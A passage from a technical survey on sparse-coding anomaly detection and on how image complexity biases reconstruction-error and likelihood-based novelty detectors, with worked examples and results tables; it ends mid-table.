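The refitting makes the residual perpendicular to every atom chosen so far, hence "orthogonal".

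The algorithm never drops an atom, so a poor early choice can increase the final error. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1)/3, and the limit is two atoms. The input (3, 2, 0) is an exact combination of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but the algorithm first picks (2, 2, 1)/3 because it matches the input slightly better than either, at 10/3 against 3 and 2. The residual is now about (0.78, −0.22, −1.11), and the best match for it is (0, 0, 1). The closest reconstruction with these two atoms is (2.5, 2.5, 0), which has a squared error of 0.5, while the best code has none. This extra error alone could make a detector raise a false alarm.

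### Learning the atoms

Most of the detectors below learn their dictionaries with K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006. With the dictionary fixed, the algorithm first codes every training input, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit. It then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the training inputs that use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. A singular value decomposition of the residuals gives the single direction and the coefficients along it that best fit them, and these replace the old atom and its coefficients. After updating all the atoms, the algorithm codes the training inputs again and repeats the cycle.

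Learning the dictionary and the sparse codes together is not a convex problem, so the result can depend on the starting atoms. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, studied the L1 version of the problem. They assume that the training inputs are sparse combinations of atoms from some reference dictionary, plus noise and a limited amount of outliers, and that these atoms are not too similar. They prove that, with high probability, the objective then has a local minimum near the reference dictionary. The number of training inputs that suffices for this grows with the cube of the number of atoms. The theorem does not show that an algorithm starting from random atoms will find this minimum.

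Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020), in *CLEANN*, cite a theorem by Vainsencher and others that limits how far the average error on new inputs can exceed the average on the training set. This margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training inputs. However, the theorem covers only new inputs from the same source as the training set, so it doesn't provide the lower limit on error for novel data that a detector would also need.

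### Four scores and a small example

A detector can turn a sparse code into a score in several ways. It can measure the error left after using a fixed number of atoms, or count the atoms needed to reach an acceptable error. With the L1 version, it can use the minimized quantity, which is a weighted sum of the error and the size of the coefficients. If each atom belongs to a known class, it can also measure how concentrated the coefficients are on one class.

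Suppose the dictionary has three atoms, one along each axis, and every known input lies close to one axis. Then (3, 0.2, 0) and (6, 0, 0) are known, while (2, 2, 0) and the much fainter (0.2, 0.2, 0) are novel because they mix two atoms equally. Each error in the table is the squared error summed over the three coordinates, and the weighted sum uses λ = 0.3. Concentration runs from 0, when the coefficients are spread evenly over the classes, to 1, when they are all in one class. Here each atom is its own class, and the code may use all three atoms.

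| Input | Error, one atom | Error, two atoms | Atoms needed for error ≤ 0.05 | Weighted sum | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.2, 0), known | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| (6, 0, 0), known | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.76 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0), novel | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0), novel | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With one atom allowed, the novel input (2, 2, 0) has 100 times the error of (3, 0.2, 0). With two atoms allowed, both errors are zero. The atoms are the same in both cases, so the detector depends entirely on a limit that is just high enough for known inputs. As with the bottleneck width, known data alone are not enough to choose this limit.

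Reconstruction error also depends on contrast. With one atom, the faint novel input has the same error as the strong known one because the faint input is so small. Dividing the error by the input's total squared size corrects this, giving 0.4% for (3, 0.2, 0) and 50% for both novel inputs. But the same division would make an almost blank patch with a little camera noise register as a strong anomaly, since random noise has no sparse code.

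The weighted sum has a different problem with contrast. Strong inputs need large coefficients, so it gives (6, 0, 0), an exact multiple of an atom, a higher score than the novel (2, 2, 0). Concentration does not depend on contrast and gets all four inputs right, but it requires class labels.

### Textures and nanofibres

Boracchi and colleagues compared several scores on photographs of textures. They chose five textures whose structure fits within a patch of 15 by 15 pixels, which favours a patch-based method. For each texture, they learned a dictionary from the left half of the photograph. They then made 20 test images by joining the right half, as known data, to part of a different texture, as novel data.

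Three of the four scores were the error with four atoms, the weighted sum with λ = 0.3, and the pair formed by the L1 code's error and the L1 norm of its coefficients. The fourth, from Adler and others, is described below. The pair clearly did best on average over the 20 images, and one combination of textures shows why. The novel texture was simpler than the known one, so its patches had similar errors but much sparser codes. In the weighted sum, the two terms offset each other, so the score could not separate novel patches from known ones. With the pair, a patch can stand out because its code is unusually sparse for its error, even if neither number is unusual alone.

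With two numbers per patch, a region replaces the threshold. Boracchi and colleagues measure how far a patch's pair lies from the average known pair, in units that account for the spread of the two numbers and the correlation between them, and flag the patch if this distance exceeds γ. A form of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that this rule flags at most a fraction 2/γ² of known patches, whatever their distribution. The guarantee is very loose. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate below 5% requires γ of about 6.3, but if the pairs followed a bell-shaped distribution, only about two known patches in a billion would lie that far out. Such a detector might miss nearly everything, so the researchers advise choosing γ by testing.

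They applied the detectors to quality control of nanofibres, a material made of very thin polymer threads, using electron-microscope images. They learned a dictionary from more than 166,000 patches of defect-free material and looked for beads (thickened pieces of fibre), films (flat layers of polymer) and holes. They tuned the detectors to raise about the same number of alarms on three images and judged the results by eye. The pair again located defects best. The error with four atoms and the weighted sum gave similar results but missed some small beads and parts of the films.

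The method from Adler and others missed films and holes altogether. These areas are nearly featureless, so a few atoms reconstruct them accurately. A detector that flags only large errors cannot find such defects, which are simpler than the intact material. The thresholds may also have added to the difference, because Boracchi and colleagues flagged patches with unusually low or high scores for the four-atom error and the weighted sum, but only those with high scores for Adler's method.

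### A separate term for outliers

Adler, Elad and colleagues, in *Sparse Coding With Anomaly Detection*, first presented in 2013 and published as a journal article in 2015, give unusual inputs a place in the model. Each input is a sparse combination of atoms, plus a small amount of noise, plus an outlier term *e* that should be zero for most inputs. The solver minimizes

½|x − Da − e|² + α(|a₁| + … + |aₚ|) + β|e|

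for all inputs together, and the size of *e* is the anomaly score.

For a given code, the best *e* follows from the residual q = x − Da. If |q| is at most β, *e* is zero. Otherwise *e* points in the same direction as *q* and has length |q| − β. The score is in effect still the amount by which the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, but the code changes. A large residual now adds to the objective in proportion to its size instead of its square, so adjusting the coefficients to fit an unfamiliar input lowers the objective by less.

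Adler and colleagues tested the method on a 30-minute heart recording with 2,492 regular beats and 40 premature ones. They took every window of 256 consecutive samples, about 0.7 seconds each, and reduced each window to 32 numbers by principal component analysis. They used K-SVD to learn a dictionary of 128 atoms for every five minutes of the recording. Over ten runs with different starting dictionaries, the method found on average 97.18% of the premature beats. It also flagged 13 other events per run, caused by noise and distortion, so about three in four of its alarms were premature beats.

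They did not remove the abnormal beats before learning the dictionary, relying on these beats being too rare, at under 2% of the total, to have much influence on the atoms. This is convenient for a monitor that has no clean training data, but the approach would work less well if a patient had many premature beats. The result also comes from a single recording.

### Rejecting faces that belong to no known person

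In face recognition, the dictionary can consist of the training images themselves. Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (2009), find an L1 code for a new face using the photographs of everyone in the database. They then rebuild the face from each person's photographs separately, using the matching coefficients, and choose the person with the smallest error. On a database of 38 people, with images reduced to 12 by 10 pixels, the method identified 92.1% of the test faces.

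The system also has to reject faces of strangers and images that are not faces. Wright and colleagues argue that the coefficients are better evidence for this than the errors, because the solver computes them using all the classes at once. They coded an unrelated picture from the internet and found its coefficients scattered across the whole database, while those of a genuine face concentrated on one person. Their sparsity concentration index measures this:

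SCI(a) = (K · maxₖ|aₖ|₁ / |a|₁ − 1) / (K − 1)

Here *K* is the number of classes, |a|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, and |aₖ|₁ is the same sum for the coefficients of class *k*. The index is the concentration in the table above. For (2, 2, 0), the largest class has half the total, so the index is (3 · 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. The system rejects an image whose index is below a chosen threshold.

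The rule worked less well outside face recognition. In *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition*, Zhang and Patel (2017) tested it with six MNIST digits as known classes and the other four as novel, over 50 random choices of digits. It did worse than their own method, which uses reconstruction errors. They explain that the index accepts a novel input if its coefficients concentrate on one class. A new class that closely resembles one known class would produce such coefficients, and it would be among the hardest to detect by any method.

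Zhang and Patel combine two errors, the error for the best-matching class and the sum of the errors for all the others. A known input should have a small error for its own class and large errors for the others, whereas a novel input's errors differ less because its coefficients are spread out. They convert each error into a probability by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the tail of the errors on known data. On a face database, using the best-class error alone did significantly worse than using both.

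In this method, the weight given to the second error, and therefore the rejection threshold, depends on how many classes will appear in testing, including the unknown ones. That number is known in an experiment but not in a deployed system. Zhang and Patel also expect the method to fail when pose, lighting or resolution vary greatly, since a new image of a known person may then not be a combination of the old ones. Wright, Ganesh and colleagues (2011), in *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition*, likewise stress that the original method assumes enough well-aligned photographs of each person. A covariate shift such as a turned head can therefore make a familiar face look novel.

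### Unusual events in video

For surveillance video, the atoms can describe small blocks of space and time instead of still patches. In *Sparse Reconstruction Cost for Abnormal Event Detection*, Cong, Yuan and Liu (2011) use a dictionary of normal events and score new events with a version of the weighted sum. Each atom has a weight based on prior information about it, so a code made of unusual atoms can get a higher score than one made of common atoms, even if both fit equally well. They report that this makes the score more robust than other criteria. The method applies to both local events, such as one person's odd movement, and global events that involve the whole scene.

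What counts as normal in a street can change over the day, so Zhao, Fei-Fei and Xing (2011), in *Online detection of unusual events in videos via dynamic sparse coding*, update the dictionary as the video arrives, without labels. A drawback, which they may accept for this purpose, is that the dictionary will gain atoms for any event that happens often enough, and the event will then stop raising alarms even if it is harmful.

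### Making known data share atoms

K-SVD usually spreads its codes over the whole dictionary, so the atoms an input uses are a poor indication of whether it is novel. Irofti, Rusu and Pătrașcu (2022), in *Dictionary Learning with Uniform Sparse Representations for Anomaly Detection*, change the training so that known data use only part of the dictionary. They add a penalty for each atom in use, based on the combined size of its coefficients across the training set. In the L1 version, when K-SVD updates an atom, the algorithm reduces this combined size by λ. If the size was below λ, the algorithm sets all the atom's coefficients to zero, so the atom stays in the dictionary but no training input uses it.

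The detector codes a new input by orthogonal matching pursuit with the full dictionary and flags the input if its code includes any atom that the known data did not use. These atoms serve to match inputs that point in unfamiliar directions. The rule does not use the reconstruction error, and it accepts any new combination of atoms that the known data did use. In the three-atom example, if known data used only the first two axes, the rule would flag (0, 0, 2) but not (2, 2, 0).

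The table gives the results on five standard datasets as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of novel inputs flagged and the share of known inputs accepted. Random guessing scores 0.5. The L0 version adds the same penalty for every atom in use, regardless of the size of its coefficient. The last column shows the best result from three common alternatives: a one-class support vector machine, local outlier factor and isolation forest.

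| Dataset | L0 version | L1 version | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | **0.806** | 0.802 | 0.706 |
| Shuttle | 0.816 | 0.926 | **0.977** |
| Pendigits | 0.768 | **0.882** | 0.861 |
| Speech | 0.551 | 0.549 | **0.592** |
| MNIST | 0.588 | **0.592** | 0.574 |

Irofti and colleagues count this as the best result on three of the five datasets, but only the lead on Satellite is large. On Pendigits, the lead is 0.02 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.108. On MNIST and Speech, every method is close to guessing. The random starting dictionary probably matters a lot here, because it determines where the bait is.

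### When novel images have sparse codes too

All these detectors work only if novel inputs require more atoms than known inputs, or different ones. Small patches of photographs often don't meet this condition. A patch of 15 by 15 pixels usually shows a smooth area, an edge or some texture, whether it comes from a picture of a cat or a lorry. A dictionary that can code edges at every angle and position in the cat picture can also code them in the lorry picture.

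An accurate sparse code doesn't prove that an image is familiar. Gribonval and colleagues note the success of wavelets, a family of predefined atoms, in compressing and cleaning up images. Wavelets give sparse codes for photographs of almost anything, even though they aren't fitted to a particular training set. Learning adapts the atoms to the known data, but if those data are varied photographs, the learned atoms may be nearly as general as wavelets.

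More atoms make the problem worse. In the three-atom example, adding the atom (1, 1, 0)/√2 reduces the one-atom error of (2, 2, 0) from 4 to 0. A large dictionary is likely to contain an atom close to any simple pattern, even one that never occurs in the known data. Blank areas, such as the films and holes in the nanofibre images, require no atoms, particularly when the detector first subtracts the average brightness, as Boracchi and colleagues' does. Neural networks that reconstruct images also tend to have low errors on simple ones.

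A patch-based detector also doesn't model how the patches fit together, so it can accept new arrangements of familiar parts, as Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder did. *Anomaly Detection Using Convolutional Sparse Models* (Carrera, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) replaces separate patches with a model of the whole image, in which each atom is a small filter that can appear at a few positions. The method also monitors how the active coefficients group together around each point. This uses more context, but the filters are still local.

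Industrial textures should suit sparse coding better, because the known data are repetitive and a dictionary can specialize, but results vary even there. In *Self-Supervised Texture Image Anomaly Detection By Fusing Normalizing Flow and Dictionary Learning*, Guo, Song and Ma (2022) compare methods by AUROC on the five textures of MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs that You and colleagues also used.

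| Texture | Plain sparse coding | CutPaste | Dictionary on learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.58 | 0.679 | **0.997** |
| Grid | 0.89 | **0.999** | 0.957 |
| Leather | 0.95 | **0.997** | 0.976 |
| Tile | 0.86 | 0.959 | **0.965** |
| Wood | 0.97 | 0.949 | **0.982** |

Plain sparse coding does well on wood and leather, but on carpet it is only slightly better than guessing. The last column shows Guo and colleagues' own method, which builds the dictionary from a neural network's features instead of pixels. The network is trained on artificial defects, made by cutting a rectangle out of an image and pasting it elsewhere, as in CutPaste. The method also adds a normalizing flow, a network that models how the features are distributed. The large gain on carpet therefore cannot be credited to the dictionary alone. On grid and leather, the additions made CutPaste slightly worse.

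*Patchwise Sparse Dictionary Learning from pre-trained Neural Network Activation Maps* (2022) is a more direct combination, applying K-SVD to the features of an already trained classifier. Javaheripi and colleagues' CLEANN uses features in a similar way to protect classifiers against Trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. For example, a classifier may work normally except on stop signs with a particular sticky note. CLEANN uses only clean images to learn one dictionary for the frequency patterns of small patches and another for the classifier's features, and treats high reconstruction errors as signs of a trigger. It reduced the success rate of several attacks to 0% with little loss of accuracy. Some of these triggers have far stronger high-frequency components than clean images do, which makes them easier to detect for a method that struggles with simple anomalies.

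In *Anomaly Detection*, an exercise from April 2026, Bertolasi (2026) asks image-processing students to build a detector using a pixel dictionary, L1 sparse coding and patches of 15 by 15 pixels, the same size that Boracchi and colleagues used in 2014. Coding each patch still requires solving an optimization problem, a step that sparse autoencoders replace with a trained encoder.

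## When reconstruction error follows image complexity

A compressor can rank images by reconstruction error without having learned anything. Suppose it divides a grey image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and replaces each block with its mean brightness, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A flat image is unchanged, so its error is 0. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes a uniform grey, so every pixel is wrong by 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25, the highest this method can produce.

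This compressor is not trained on any data, so its error cannot reflect whether an image is familiar. Yet with ordinary photographs as the known data, its AUROC would be 0 for flat images and 1 for checkerboards. An autoencoder also has to discard detail, so its error may partly measure how much detail an image has. If so, the autoencoder would tend to miss novel images that are simpler than the known ones, and it could detect more complex ones well without having learned what the known images have in common.

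### Measuring complexity

One measure is the Shannon entropy of an image's grey levels:

H = −Σₛ p(s) · log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of pixels with grey level *s*. An image with only one grey level has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, an image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling them leaves the entropy unchanged.

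The size of a compressed image file does depend on how the pixels are arranged. It gives an upper bound on the image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No algorithm can compute this length in general. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) divide the number of bits in a losslessly compressed file by the number of values in the image to get *L*(*x*), in bits per dimension.

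The table compares both measures with the error of the 2-by-2 compressor, for grey images of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Image | Entropy (bits) | Lossless file | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | very small | 0 |
| Left half black, right half white | 1 | very small | 0 |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 1 | very small | 0.25 |
| Smooth ramp through 32 greys | 5 | very small | 0.0003 |
| Random greys | about 7.8 | hardly compressed | about 0.06 |

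Neither measure predicts the error exactly. The ramp has much higher entropy than the checkerboard, but its error is about a thousand times smaller. Both images have small file sizes because both follow a simple rule, but the checkerboard is the worst possible input for this compressor. Contrast also affects the error but barely changes either measure. A checkerboard with brightnesses of 0.45 and 0.55 has the same entropy as the black and white one and about the same file size, but a hundredth of the error.

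### Flat images, noise and the digit 1

*Label-Assisted Memory Autoencoder for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) tested how complexity affects trained autoencoders. In one experiment, a plain autoencoder was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Its AUROC was 0 on constant images, in which every pixel has the same value, meaning that it reconstructed every constant image better than every photograph. On images of random pixels, its AUROC was 1.0. The untrained compressor would also get 0 on the constant images and close to 1 on the noise.

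Results on other novel images were less extreme. The same autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.550 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and 0.717 on FashionMNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothing. The clothing pictures have plain black backgrounds and compress to much smaller files than the photographs, so an error that followed file size would have given an AUROC near 0. Their high contrast may explain the difference, since a mistake at a sharp edge between black and white adds more to the reconstruction error than one at a faint edge.

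Flat images can also be hard to reconstruct. With FashionMNIST as the known data, the plain autoencoder scored 0.681 on constant images. It had learned to reproduce black backgrounds and may not have been able to produce a uniform mid-grey.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on nine of the MNIST digits and treated the tenth as novel, as Yoon and colleagues did. The table gives the average entropy of each held-out digit and the plain autoencoder's AUROC before and after correcting for entropy.

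| Held-out digit | Average entropy | AUROC | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 0.814 | 0.783 |
| 1 | 0.94 | **0.127** | **0.270** |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| 6 | 1.71 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| 7 | 1.42 | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.905 | 0.891 |
| 9 | 1.59 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

The digit 1 has by far the lowest entropy and the lowest AUROC. The correlation between entropy and uncorrected AUROC is 0.94 across all ten digits and still 0.78 without the 1. For MNIST, though, entropy largely measures how much ink a digit has, and a digit with less ink has fewer bright pixels to reconstruct incorrectly.

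Entropy does not explain every result. The 9 is slightly more complex than the 4, but its AUROC is 0.17 lower, which fits Yoon and colleagues' idea that a network can build a 9 from the strokes of other digits. The 0 has the highest entropy but only the sixth-highest AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues call novel images "plain" if they are less complex than the known ones and "fancy" if they are more complex. They conclude that plain images with a semantic shift, such as a digit 1 among other digits, are the hardest kind to detect.

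### Correlation between and within datasets

To test whether reconstruction error follows image complexity, Zhang and colleagues trained one autoencoder on handwritten digits and another on natural images. They measured the entropy and reconstruction error of 10,000 test images from each dataset and found a correlation of 0.795 between the two across all 20,000.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools two datasets and two networks. For example, if four digits had (entropy, error) values of (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), in arbitrary units, and four photographs had (6, 6), (6, 7), (7, 6) and (7, 7), the correlation would be 0 within each group but 0.96 over all eight images. The pooled correlation shows only that the photographs have higher entropy and higher error. Their errors might be higher for a reason other than entropy, such as colour or a network that had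 not learned its data as well.

Correlations within a single dataset avoid this problem. Rao and Moyer measured them in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) for rectified-flow models, a type of image generator used in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Given a mixture of an image and random noise, such a model learns to predict the difference between the two. They mixed an image with several samples of noise and averaged the model's predictions. The noise averages out to roughly zero, so the average prediction should be close to the original image, and its squared distance from the image works as a reconstruction error.

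| Dataset | Correlation with compressed size, training images | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | **0.83** |
| SVHN | 0.85 | **0.88** |
| TinyImageNet | 0.53 | **0.78** |

SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, compressed size accounts for about 69% of the variance in reconstruction error (the square of the 0.83 correlation), even though all the images come from the same source. The correlation is lower for training images, probably because the model has memorized some complex ones and reconstructs them unusually well.

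These figures show that complexity and error can be strongly linked without any difference between datasets, and that the link persists in recent image generators. They do not confirm the 0.795, because these models are not autoencoders.

### Dividing the error by complexity

Zhang and colleagues correct for complexity by dividing the reconstruction error by a function of entropy:

corrected error = |x − x̂|² / (log(H + 1) + 10⁻⁹)

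The tiny constant prevents division by zero. In the MNIST test, the correction raised the plain autoencoder's AUROC for six digits, left it unchanged for two, and lowered it for digits 0 and 8, which have the highest entropies. The average over the ten digits rose from 0.718 to 0.739, and more than two-thirds of that gain came from digit 1.

Even for the 1, the corrected AUROC of 0.270 is much worse than guessing. The logarithm makes the correction mild: at the average entropies in the table, the divisor is about 0.66 for a 1 and 0.99 for the other digits, so the errors of 1s rise by about half relative to the rest. This increase is too small if a typical 1 has less than half the error of a typical known digit. For the 0, the correction works in the wrong direction because it lowers the errors of a novel digit that the autoencoder had reconstructed badly.

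Zhang and colleagues' full detector does much better on the 1, mostly because it adds a classifier and a memory of typical codes for each class. These additions alone raise the AUROC to 0.728, and the entropy correction then raises it to 0.901.

The full detector also had an AUROC of 1.0 on constant images, with either CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST as the known data. The formula practically guarantees this result. A constant image has H = 0, so log(H + 1) is also 0, and the detector divides the error by 10⁻⁹, increasing it a billionfold. The detector flags the image because it is constant, so it would also flag a constant image from the training set.

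Changing one pixel of a flat 32-by-32 grey image raises its entropy from zero to about 0.0077 (with natural logarithms) and makes the divisor about 7.7 million times larger. If the reconstruction error stayed the same, the score would fall by that factor. Camera noise would have a similar effect, so a perfect AUROC on synthetic flat images is weak evidence that the method would detect photographs of a blank wall. A program that flagged every image with H = 0 would get the same AUROC on the constant images without a neural network.

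Rao and Moyer instead divide the error by the size of the image's JPEG file to tell whether the image was in the training set. Images inside and outside the training set come from the same source and have about the same average complexity, so the correction mainly removes variation unrelated to membership. The AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.849 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.764 to 0.930 on TinyImageNet. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of CIFAR-10 training images identified rose from 3% to 28%.

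The right divisor depends on the file format. Rao and Moyer fitted the relationship

error ∝ sizeᵝ

and found that β was 1.08 for JPEG on CIFAR-10, 0.49 for PNG and 0.33 for WebP. With β near 0.5, an image whose PNG file is four times as large has only about twice the error. Dividing by the full PNG size would then halve its score relative to the simpler image and create a bias in the opposite direction. On TinyImageNet the exponents were 1.14, 0.78 and 0.57, so they vary with the dataset too. A developer can estimate the exponent from held-out known images, which requires no novel data, but it may not hold for images far simpler or more complex than those.

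### The same bias in likelihoods

Researchers had already found a similar bias in generative models that estimate how probable an image is. Such a model should assign a lower likelihood to novel data than to the kind of data it was trained on. Likelihood is closely related to reconstruction error. In a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range of possible codes instead of one, reconstruction error is one of the two terms in the usual estimate of the negative log-likelihood.

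In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a model that converts images into codes by reversible steps. They report negative log-likelihoods in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers in SVHN averaged 2.39, so the model assigned a higher likelihood to a kind of image it was not trained on. Constant images had the highest likelihood, at 0.59. When the researchers trained Glow on SVHN instead, CIFAR-10 did not get the higher likelihood. Two other types of model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN after training on CIFAR-10.

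Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Points from a narrower bell curve with the same mean lie closer to the peak, so their average density under the model is higher than that of the training data. They derived an approximate version of this argument for a simplified Glow. Consistent with the argument, moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

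Serrà and colleagues attribute the effect to complexity. They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and compared likelihood with compressed size across 12 datasets. The correlations were between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and file format. These figures also pool very different datasets, so on their own they are open to the same objection as Zhang and colleagues' 0.795.

In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues also averaged images of random pixels over increasingly large blocks and enlarged the results to the original size. Likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. Since only the block size changed, they conclude that complexity plays a major role. But averaging also lowers contrast. Averaging independent pixels over 2-by-2 blocks halves their standard deviation, and averaging over the whole image leaves a nearly uniform mid-grey. Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation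 predicts the same result, so the experiment does not distinguish the effect of complexity from that of variance.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a third explanation, which is that in high dimensions the most probable point can be far from nearly all the data. For example, if a code consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the most probable code is all zeros, but almost every sample is about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 away from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues therefore propose testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of known data, so that a detector can also flag likelihoods that are too high, much as Boracchi and colleagues flagged unusually low errors.

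Such a test finds constant images but can miss less extreme cases. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) found that with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the codes of house-number images also lay about 55.4 from zero. A typicality test on this distance had an AUROC of 0.479. Osada and colleagues suggest that novelty moves these codes away from zero while simplicity moves them closer, and that the two effects happen to cancel.

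Newer models show this bias too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects likelihoods in diffusion models, and Rao and Moyer found that their rectified-flow model gave higher likelihoods to simpler CIFAR-10 images.

### Subtracting the file size

Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood by subtracting the compressed size:

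S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher *S* means a more novel image. The score compares the trained model with a general-purpose compressor. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits for a known photograph that PNG stores in 5, and 2.5 bits for a house number that PNG stores in 3. The house number looks more familiar by likelihood alone. The corrected scores are −1.5 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, which now looks more novel because the model saves fewer bits on it relative to PNG.

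With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA. The score has no parameters to tune, but the choice of compressor can greatly affect the results. With FashionMNIST as the known data and MNIST as the novel data, Glow's corrected AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG 2000. Better compressors tended to work better, though JPEG 2000 beat FLIF on SVHN.

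Osada and colleagues found that the correction can fail when the known data are simpler than the novel data. In their tests, its AUROC was 0.941 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the novel data, but 0.081 when the two were swapped. This may be because a model can save more bits on complex images. If a model trained on house numbers needed 60% as many bits as the compressor for every image, a house number would go from 3 bits to 1.8, a score of −1.2, and a photograph from 5 bits to 3, a score of −2. The photograph's lower score would make it look more familiar. But simple known data do not always cause this failure. In Serrà and colleagues' tests with FashionMNIST as the known data, the corrected score detected photographs almost perfectly.

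Osada and colleagues instead keep complexity as a separate variable. They pair each known image's compressed size with the likelihood of its code. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to these pairs and flag images whose pair is improbable. Boracchi and colleagues treated the reconstruction error and the size of the sparse code in much the same way. With Glow, Osada and colleagues' score had an AUROC of 0.915 on SVHN when CIFAR-10 was the known data, and 0.980 with the datasets swapped. With another model, ResFlow, the AUROC on the swapped datasets was only 0.660. Because the method also flags images for unusual complexity alone, these results do not show how much the model's likelihood contributed.

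### Comparing errors before and after restoration

Liu and Zeng (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, train a network to restore degraded images. They keep one pixel from each 4-by-4 block, copy it over the whole block and train a variational autoencoder to recover the original. The restoration should improve a known image more than a novel one, because the network has learned what detail is usually missing. If x₋ is the degraded image and x̂ the restored one, the improvement is

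E(x) = e(x, x₋) − e(x, x̂)

where *e* is the error between two images. A low value indicates novelty.

The improvement also depends on how much damage the degradation did. Suppose it gives a known photograph an error of 0.020, which the network reduces to 0.008, an improvement of 0.012. A novel image with stronger contrast might start at 0.060 and end at 0.045. The network restored it much less well in relative terms, but the improvement of 0.015 is larger. Liu and Zeng therefore add the change in compressed size, with a weight λ, to get their error-reduction score:

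ER(x) = E(x) + λ · (L(x) − L(x₋))

The added term works well for novel images that are simple but have strong contrast. A white digit on a black background has a large pixel error but loses little file size, so it gets a smaller bonus than a photograph. The term can make a novel image look more familiar if the image is more complex than the known ones, because it may then lose more file size. Liu and Zeng leave the term out when restoration makes the image worse, which helps with random noise.

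The table compares three scores from a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Novel data | Likelihood | Serrà's correction | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.976 | **0.987** |
| FashionMNIST | 0.032 | **0.987** | 0.984 |
| SVHN | 0.209 | 0.938 | **0.954** |
| LSUN | **0.833** | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| CelebA | **0.676** | 0.310 | 0.621 |
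| Noise | **1.000** | 0.042 | **1.000** |
| Constant | 0.015 | **1.000** | **1.000** |

Error reduction has the best average of the three, at 0.886, and avoids the near-total failures of the other two. But it does worse than plain likelihood on LSUN and CelebA, the two sets of photographs that look most like the known data overall. Its perfect score on constant images again follows largely from how the method is defined. Degrading a flat image changes nothing, so with squared error the first term and the file-size term are both zero, and the improvement cannot be positive.

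Liu and Zeng found that the average AUROC was lowest without the file-size term and levelled off once λ reached 0.5 to 1, depending on the error function. A larger λ gives file size more influence on the score, so the levelling off suggests that file size determines much of the ranking. They also used results on the novel datasets to choose the type and amount of degradation, as Cai and colleagues did to choose code width. The average AUROC was 0.844 with 2 by 2 blocks and 0.780 with 16 by 16 blocks.

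### Comparing the detector with file size alone

A developer can check how much a detector's performance depends on image complexity by scoring the same test images by file size, which needs no training. The check should try both large and small files as signs of novelty, because novel images may be simpler or more complex than the known ones. If flagging large files gives an AUROC of *A*, flagging small files gives 1 − *A*.

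Serrà and colleagues report the scores for large files, from which the column for small files follows. The known data are again CIFAR-10.

| Novel data | Flag large files | Flag small files | Glow likelihood | Corrected likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
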